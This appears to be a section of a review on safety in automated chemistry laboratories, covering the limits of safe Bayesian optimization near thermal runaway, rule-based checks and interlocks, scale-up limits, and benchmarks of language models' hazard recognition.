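A safe search could use numeric readings instead, such as the mixture's temperature, but it assumes that nearby settings give similar results, which is often untrue in chemistry. In a hypothetical example, a vial sits in a heating block. The reaction gives off heat at a rate that doubles with every 10 °C rise, and the vial loses heat to the block in proportion to their temperature difference. The vial contains enough reagent to heat the mixture by 150 °C, and the chemists want the mixture to stay below 120 °C.

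| Block temperature | Highest mixture temperature | Headroom below 120 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 61 °C | 59 °C |
| 70 °C | 72 °C | 48 °C |
| 80 °C | 86 °C | 34 °C |
| 84 °C | 97 °C | 23 °C |
| 85 °C | about 235 °C | −115 °C |

With the block at 85 °C, the reaction makes heat faster at every mixture temperature than the vial can lose it, so the mixture heats up until the reagent runs out.

Suppose the chemists have run the vial at 60, 70 and 80 °C. The headroom fell by at most 1.4 °C per degree, and they set the Lipschitz constant to 3, more than double that rate. The headroom measured at 80 °C was 34 °C. If the thermometer is never wrong by more than 1 °C, LoSBO's rule gives (34 − 1)/3 = 11 and certifies every block temperature up to 91 °C, but the vial ignites at 84 to 85 °C. A GP whose length scale fits these three readings, where the headroom falls slowly, is likely to certify unsafe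 temperatures too.

The constant would have to be at least 138 to cover the jump. The run at 80 °C would then certify only the next quarter of a degree, and a search starting at 60 °C would need about 80 runs to reach 84 °C.

The peak-temperature limit failed because the curve jumps straight past it. A 5 °C limit on self-heating, the temperature of the mixture minus that of the block, works much better here. Self-heating is 2.4 °C with the block at 70 °C and reaches 5 °C at about 78 °C, rising by less than 0.6 °C per degree of block temperature up to that point. With a slope limit of 0.6 and thermometers accurate to 0.2 °C, a run at 70 °C certifies 74 °C as safe, and the search ends just below 78 °C, about six degrees short of ignition. If the reaction rate doubles every 10 °C, a vial like this ignites when its self-heating reaches about 14 °C, however strong the reaction is, so a 5 °C limit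 would leave a margin for other reactions too.

Solvent is a categorical variable, so the safety margin has no slope between one solvent and another. At 80 °C, water is 20 °C below its boiling point and tetrahydrofuran is 14 °C above its own. If the software counts a switch of solvent as a distance of 10 and uses a Lipschitz constant of 1, it will use a run in water to certify tetrahydrofuran at 80 °C with a margin of 10 °C, although the margin actually falls by 34 °C. The data from water can't reveal this error, so the laboratory needs a written boiling-point rule and a separate model and seed for each solvent.

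Jumps affect ordinary optimization too. In 2022 tests by Hickman and colleagues, a GP-based planner matched or beat Gryffin on two smooth functions, but Gryffin, which uses a different kind of model, did better on two rugged ones.

### Rules, simulations and interlocks

Laboratories protect against jumps like these mainly with rules that apply whatever the model predicts. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a gate that simulates each protocol first and checks it against container volumes, clearances, stirring speeds and a table of incompatible chemicals.

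In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn written safety rules into automatic checks. Given a rule against combining hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, a mixture that releases chlorine gas, the model extracts the two substances, the relevant actions (pouring, transferring and mixing) and the condition to test. The software compiles these into a monitor that stops a robot from pouring one of the substances into a container that holds the other.

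In simulation, with rules from sources the model had not trained on, training reduced the rate of unsafe events from 39.5 percent to 23.8 percent. The robots had monitors in both cases, so the difference measures the effect of training, not of monitoring. The trained model reproduced the exact condition to test for only 23 percent of the rules, so a person should review each monitor once, which is far less work than reviewing every experiment.

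Applying a rule also requires information about the state of the laboratory. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) points out that the danger of spinning a sample in a centrifuge depends on what is in the tube and whether the rotor has a seal, and that the machine's commands normally include neither. Mobile robots also lack some of this information. *PREVENT* (2025) reports that their usual distance and force sensors miss small hazards such as a dropped vial, a contaminated glove or a spill.

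Tables of incompatible chemicals are of little use for predicting heat, which depends on amounts and timing. *Safe-SDL* instead relies on simulating the whole path from the current state to the target before each action, and on stopping the run if the measurements depart from the prediction. The simulation requires the rate at which the reaction releases heat. This is unknown for a new reaction, so *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions until experiments have measured it. Automated laboratories have already had robot collisions, mix-ups of materials that brought incompatible reagents together, and exothermic excursions under conditions that an AI recommended.

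Limits on concentration and volume protect a laboratory even when the simulation is wrong. Each well in the plate that Liu and colleagues used contained 2 micromoles of starting material in 0.2 mL of liquid. If the reaction released 500 kJ per mole, a well would release 1 joule and warm by less than 2 °C, even with no cooling. The temperature rise depends on concentration, so at 1 mole per liter, a hundred times as concentrated, the same reaction could heat the liquid by about 170 °C in a well or in a ten-liter vessel. Volume determines the total energy released, about 100 joules in the well and 5 million in the vessel. A laboratory therefore needs a cap on both concentration and volume, and a recipe that was harmless in a well needs a new safety review before anyone scales it up.

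Interlocks have to work faster than the hazard develops. *Safe-SDL* mentions a heating technique that passes 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to react.

Automation also gives safety checks more chances to miss something. A laboratory that runs 200 reactions a day runs 73,000 a year. If one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and the checks catch 95 percent of these, about four dangerous reactions a year still reach the robots. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a laboratory more autonomy after it has run without incident, typically for hundreds of operations. But 300 clean runs can only rule out incident rates above about 1 percent, and a 1 percent rate would mean two incidents a day in this laboratory. Such a record is therefore weak evidence about the risk of rare and severe accidents.

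There is still little evidence from working laboratories. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares self-driving laboratories with self-driving cars and argues that safety has to become central as the laboratories take on a wider range of chemistry. Most work since then consists of designs, simulations and benchmarks.

### Experiments proposed by language models

Language models encode a good deal of chemistry, which helps a search start from promising reaction conditions. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) combines a language model's proposals with a GP that refines them. On simulated versions of four well-known reactions, the combination matched or beat the final yield of a standard Bayesian optimizer with far fewer experiments. A method that used a language model without the GP started well but stalled far below the best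 yield.

The score in that test was yield alone. All four reactions had the same search range, which allowed the solvent to be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent water. One was the Grignard reaction, whose reagents react violently with water and often release flammable gas. In a simulator, a wet Grignard reaction is just a poor result. A real laboratory with that search range would need a rule against adding water to the Grignard reaction, and a chemist can write down this kind of limit in advance.

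Liu and colleagues' agent made a safer kind of choice. It decided only which finished reactions to measure, so a poor choice would waste an injection. In replays of the recorded data, it measured the best reaction at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

Tests of hazard judgment give less reason for confidence. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios. The best model answered 87 percent of the text questions correctly. When the models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none scored above 70 percent, and they did worse on chemistry than on biology or physics. Giving them reference documents often lowered their scores. A small model scored highest on hazards, partly because it wrote longer lists, and it lost its lead when every model had to name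 the same number of hazards.

Suppose a model has a 68 percent chance of finding each hazard in a plan, about the top score in that test. If a plan has five hazards and the model's misses are independent, it finds all five only about 14.5 percent of the time.

Those models are about two years old, and newer ones are more capable, but more recent tests show similar gaps. *LABSHIELD* (2026) tested 33 models that can interpret images and found that good multiple-choice scores did not predict safe behavior. The models consistently underestimated the most severe hazards, though those that reason step by step did so less often.

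In *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), 13 models did well on basic questions about molecules but were much worse at predicting real reactions from unpublished laboratory data. Their safety behavior, including which syntheses they refused, varied with how the question represented the molecule and with the amount of reasoning. A hazard check should give the same answer however the chemical is written, and a table of substances does this once the software has identified the chemical.

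*Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* distinguishes security, which concerns intentional harm, from safety, which concerns accidents. A model can perform well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might refuse to make an illegal drug but fail to notice that a mixture will overheat.

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) concludes that hazard databases, authorization and interlocks work most reliably outside the model whose output they check. A language model can still review each protocol as an extra check, provided it can refuse an experiment but cannot approve one that the rules reject. Its false alarms waste time, but the rules and interlocks can still catch hazards it overlooks.
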